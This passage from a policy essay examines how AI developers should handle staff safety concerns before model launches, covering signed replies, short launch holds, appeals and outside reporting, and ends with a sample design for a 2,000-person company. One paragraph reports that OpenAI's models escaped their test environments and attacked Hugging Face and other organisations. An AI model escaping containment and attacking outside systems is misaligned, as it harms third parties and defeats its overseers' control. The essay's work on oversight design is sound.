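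The recipient also has to understand the concern. A compliance officer who specializes in expense fraud can't judge whether a model's refusals will hold up against a new kind of prompt. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Either structure could supply experts to judge a concern, but it matters to the tester whether those experts report to someone with a launch date to meet.

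A board committee is furthest from that pressure, and there is some evidence that one has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had often asked for more information before a final review. This is better evidence than a policy document because it describes what the committee did. But the testimony doesn't establish whether a staff member's concern prompted either request, and a committee that reviews finished reports may never learn about the three days.

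No single recipient has everything the tester needs, so a company should combine several. A small office with its own technical staff could receive concerns and gather evidence, while a board committee appoints the office's head and hears appeals. The launch manager should still answer the objection, because he may know something the tester doesn't, but somebody else should decide whether his answer is good enough.

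A right of appeal, which OpenAI's policy lacks, matters most when the first decision-maker has a stake in the result. The appeal should go to someone who doesn't report to that person. It has to come before launch if anyone will be able to download the model, but it can wait a few days if the company can still withdraw the model.

### What a concern can force

Reaching the right person may achieve nothing if that person has no duty to respond. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which republished a New York Times report, describes emails in which two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security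 measures. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

The account comes from employees who spoke anonymously, though the Times saw the messages. It is unclear whether better monitoring would have stopped the attack. But the warning was specific and reached top executives in time, and the reply was about the schedule. The two employees needed a procedure that required an executive to answer their point about monitoring, and a more accessible hotline wouldn't have helped them.

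Under the weakest arrangement, managers are free to ignore a concern without giving a reason. This takes no effort to run and can't cause a deadlock, but it is also the arrangement most likely to convince staff that objecting is futile.

A stronger rule requires the decision-maker to reply in writing with reasons. Someone who has to sign the reply will find it awkward to write "we need to release on time." The reply also shows the tester whether anyone understood her objection. The main argument against the rule, made by lawyers, is that a written warning and rejection could become evidence in a lawsuit. That risk is real, but the same document protects a company that had good reasons.

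OpenAI already does part of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the company's promise to document relevant reports to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. The evaluation also quotes a promise that employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. A tester could use the summary to check whether the group knew about the shortened test, but it might not answer her objection. The promise also doesn't help if her concern never reaches the group.

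A company can go further by attaching the objection to the document that executives sign when they approve a launch. NASA's joint statements of a dissent work similarly. The tester's own words reach the decision-makers, and nobody who signs can later claim not to have known. But executives would learn to skip a long list of routine objections, so the tester should have to state on one page what could go wrong, what evidence she has and what would change her mind.

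The strongest option is a temporary hold, which gives reviewers time to examine a concern before the launch. But staff could use holds to block everything. If each of the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier petition could hold one launch for two working days, they could block all launches for about three years by acting one after another.

Most of them would never do that, but a company can't rely on it. A two-day hold can settle whether the team tested the final version, but not the wider disagreement among staff about whether to build or release the most powerful models at all. The board has to deal with that disagreement, ideally after hearing from many staff at once.

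Holds on launches need limits. A hold should require a specific claim that somebody can check within a few days. It should last two working days and apply only once to each launch unless new evidence appears. Reviewers should combine objections that make the same point. If 50 people object to the same test, the company then has only one question to answer, and the number of objections gives it a strong reason to do so.

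The company also has to decide what happens if a hold runs out before anyone reaches a decision. Letting the launch go ahead automatically gives its supporters a reason to stall, while keeping it blocked gives its opponents one. A reasonable compromise is to let the launch proceed only if the company can withdraw the model later.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 covered its largest reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. The pause shows that the company can stop work and survive, though some executives will say that any hold is too expensive. Because the pause followed decisions by senior leaders, it doesn't show that executives would let a tester start one.

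Holds and written replies also need to cover more than public launches. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company's responsibility starts in training. A procedure that begins only when someone schedules a release would have started too late for the two OpenAI employees, who were worried about the tests themselves. Staff should be able to use the procedure before a large training run, a risky test or the first use of a model inside the company.

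### Going outside the company

The National Whistleblower Center advises against using internal channels because company lawyers are "not obligated to report those complaints to the government" (quoted by AIWI). Someone who reports only internally may also lack legal protection, as *Digital Realty* showed for the Dodd-Frank Act, and may alert the people they are accusing.

This advice makes most sense for someone who has evidence of a crime and a regulator willing to investigate it. The tester has neither. Nobody outside the company can postpone Thursday's launch on the grounds that three days of testing are too few, and she would have to reveal confidential information to ask. If she avoided the internal channel, she would give up the only route that could work in time.

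AIWI suggests that insiders ask themselves whether senior management is likely to be unaware of the problem, and whether a report would suit the company's commercial interests. If executives don't know that a team skipped a test, telling them may be enough. If they shortened the testing themselves to meet a launch date, reporting this through a hotline probably won't help, and the case for going outside the company is stronger. AIWI also recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern.

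Companies have good reasons to want to hear concerns first. They can often fix a problem faster than a regulator can, and staff who trust the internal route have less reason to give documents to a journalist. Transformer described a good channel as a potential "pressure valve" for AI companies, while acknowledging that executives fear giving staff licence to release trade secrets. But a company shouldn't require staff to report internally first, because that would force someone to warn an executive before telling a regulator about that executive's misconduct. It can instead encourage staff to come to it first by responding faster than outsiders do.

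The economist Albert Hirschman gave another reason for keeping the outside route open. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that people unhappy with an organisation can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"), and that managers listen more carefully to complaints from people who could credibly leave. A contract tester on a six-month visa lacks the leverage of a researcher whom three competitors want to hire, so a legal right to go to a regulator may be her only credible threat.

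Hirschman also warned that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Suppose a red team has ten members who decide independently whether to raise a given danger. Two would each raise it with probability 0.6, and the other eight with probability 0.05. The chance that at least one of them raises it is 89%. If the two outspoken members resign in protest, it falls to 34%.

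*'Gambling with our lives'*, a 2026 KSL.com article, reports that a number of AI employees have publicly quit over safety. Their departures may put pressure on executives, but each one can also leave behind a team that raises fewer concerns. Whether quitting is worthwhile depends partly on whether the company was listening to the person. Letting staff take concerns to an outside body without resigning gives them some of the leverage they would have by quitting.

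The hardest practical problem is secrecy, because an outside expert can't judge a test without details that might help a competitor or someone who wants to misuse the model. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that some of the material in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of the researchers may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Korbak and colleagues wrote that staff are "left guessing where the line is" if the company now dismisses people for conduct it considered normal a month earlier.

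A company can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in advance with two or three outside organisations on what staff may show them and how. These organisations would sign confidentiality agreements, which must still allow them to talk to regulators. AIWI offers a more limited service, Third Opinion, that lets insiders ask independent experts anonymous questions without revealing confidential information. The tester could use it to ask how long red-teaming usually takes, but not whether a particular result is alarming.

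Companies also need a duty to respond to outsiders. The New York Times report described independent security researchers who had found ways to read OpenAI employees' internal messages and who said the company initially disregarded them.

### A design for a developer with 2,000 staff

A hypothetical developer has about 2,000 staff and a red team of 12, and makes roughly 40 major safety decisions a year, including on large training runs, first internal uses and public launches. It sets up a three-person concerns office, and two of its members have experience testing models. The board's safety committee appoints the head of the office, and executives can't dismiss that person.

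On Monday, the office asks all 12 members of the red team what their tests left out. One tester answers that nobody has checked whether the final version still gives instructions for fraud. She can sign her objection or ask the office to present the point as its own finding. The office can plausibly do that because it also asks the same questions about a quarter of the decisions nobody has objected to.

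On Tuesday, the office checks the test logs and sends its finding to the launch manager. He replies on Wednesday that earlier tests covered fraud. The office's experts disagree because the company has retrained the model since those tests, so the office puts the launch on hold for Thursday and Friday. The red team runs the missing test during those two days. On Monday, the safety committee sees the objection, the manager's reply and the new results, and signs a decision that gives its reasons. The office tells the tester the decision that day, and she can appeal to the board's committee.

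Two days are enough to check the danger she considers most serious, though they won't replace the eleven her team lost. If the results are bad, the committee can give her another week.

The workload looks manageable. Suppose staff object to 12 of the 40 decisions. The office would review those and 7 of the other 28. At six working days each, the 19 reviews would take 114 days. Another 60 smaller concerns at two days each would bring the total to 234 days, or about one person's working year. A staff of three would leave room for holidays and for weeks with several launches. Even if every objection led to a hold, the company would lose 24 working days of launch time, spread over 12 decisions. These figures are guesses, and the company should replace them with its own after a year.

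| Part of the design | Step it serves | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Asking every tester before a decision | Noticing and raising | Experiments on how witnesses leave reporting to each other; nobody has tested this remedy |
| Unprompted reviews | Raising | The model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel |
| Office outside the management chain | Reaching a decision-maker | The expert panel's criticism of Boeing, where managers could investigate reports from their own staff |
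| Answer before the launch | Reaching a decision-maker in time | Fast trial reviews at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, though these still took 7.5 business days |
| Signed reply attached to the decision | Weighing on the merits | Experience at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without a comparison group |
| Two-day hold | Weighing on the merits, in time | Argument |
| Appeal to the board's committee | Weighing on the merits | Kolter's testimony that such a committee has delayed models; argument for the rest |
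| Public list inside the company of promised actions and their dates | Carrying out the decision | Practice in nuclear inspections |
| Agreed outside experts and a paid independent lawyer | Raising, and weighing on the merits | Argument, including Hirschman's |
| Comparing careers after a year | No harm to the person who spoke up | Surveys in which staff reported poor reviews and missed promotions after dissenting |

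The design leaves out escrow because 12 testers answer the same questions before every decision, so the office can already see whether two of them share a worry. Escrow would be more useful for misconduct by a particular executive, where the witnesses may work in different departments and not know each other.

This design could fail in several ways. The office might become friendly with the launch managers it deals with every week, so its technical staff should rotate back to other teams after two years, and the board's committee should check that they don't suffer for it. Executives could cut the office's budget. A safety committee that has already decided to launch can sign a plausible reply to almost any concern, and only a later review of many files would reveal this.

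A company that isn't ready to adopt all of these measures could start with the signed reply, which needs no new staff. Requiring one could have forced an OpenAI executive to address the two employees' point about monitoring. Signed replies also create the records that outside reviewers would need to judge the rest.
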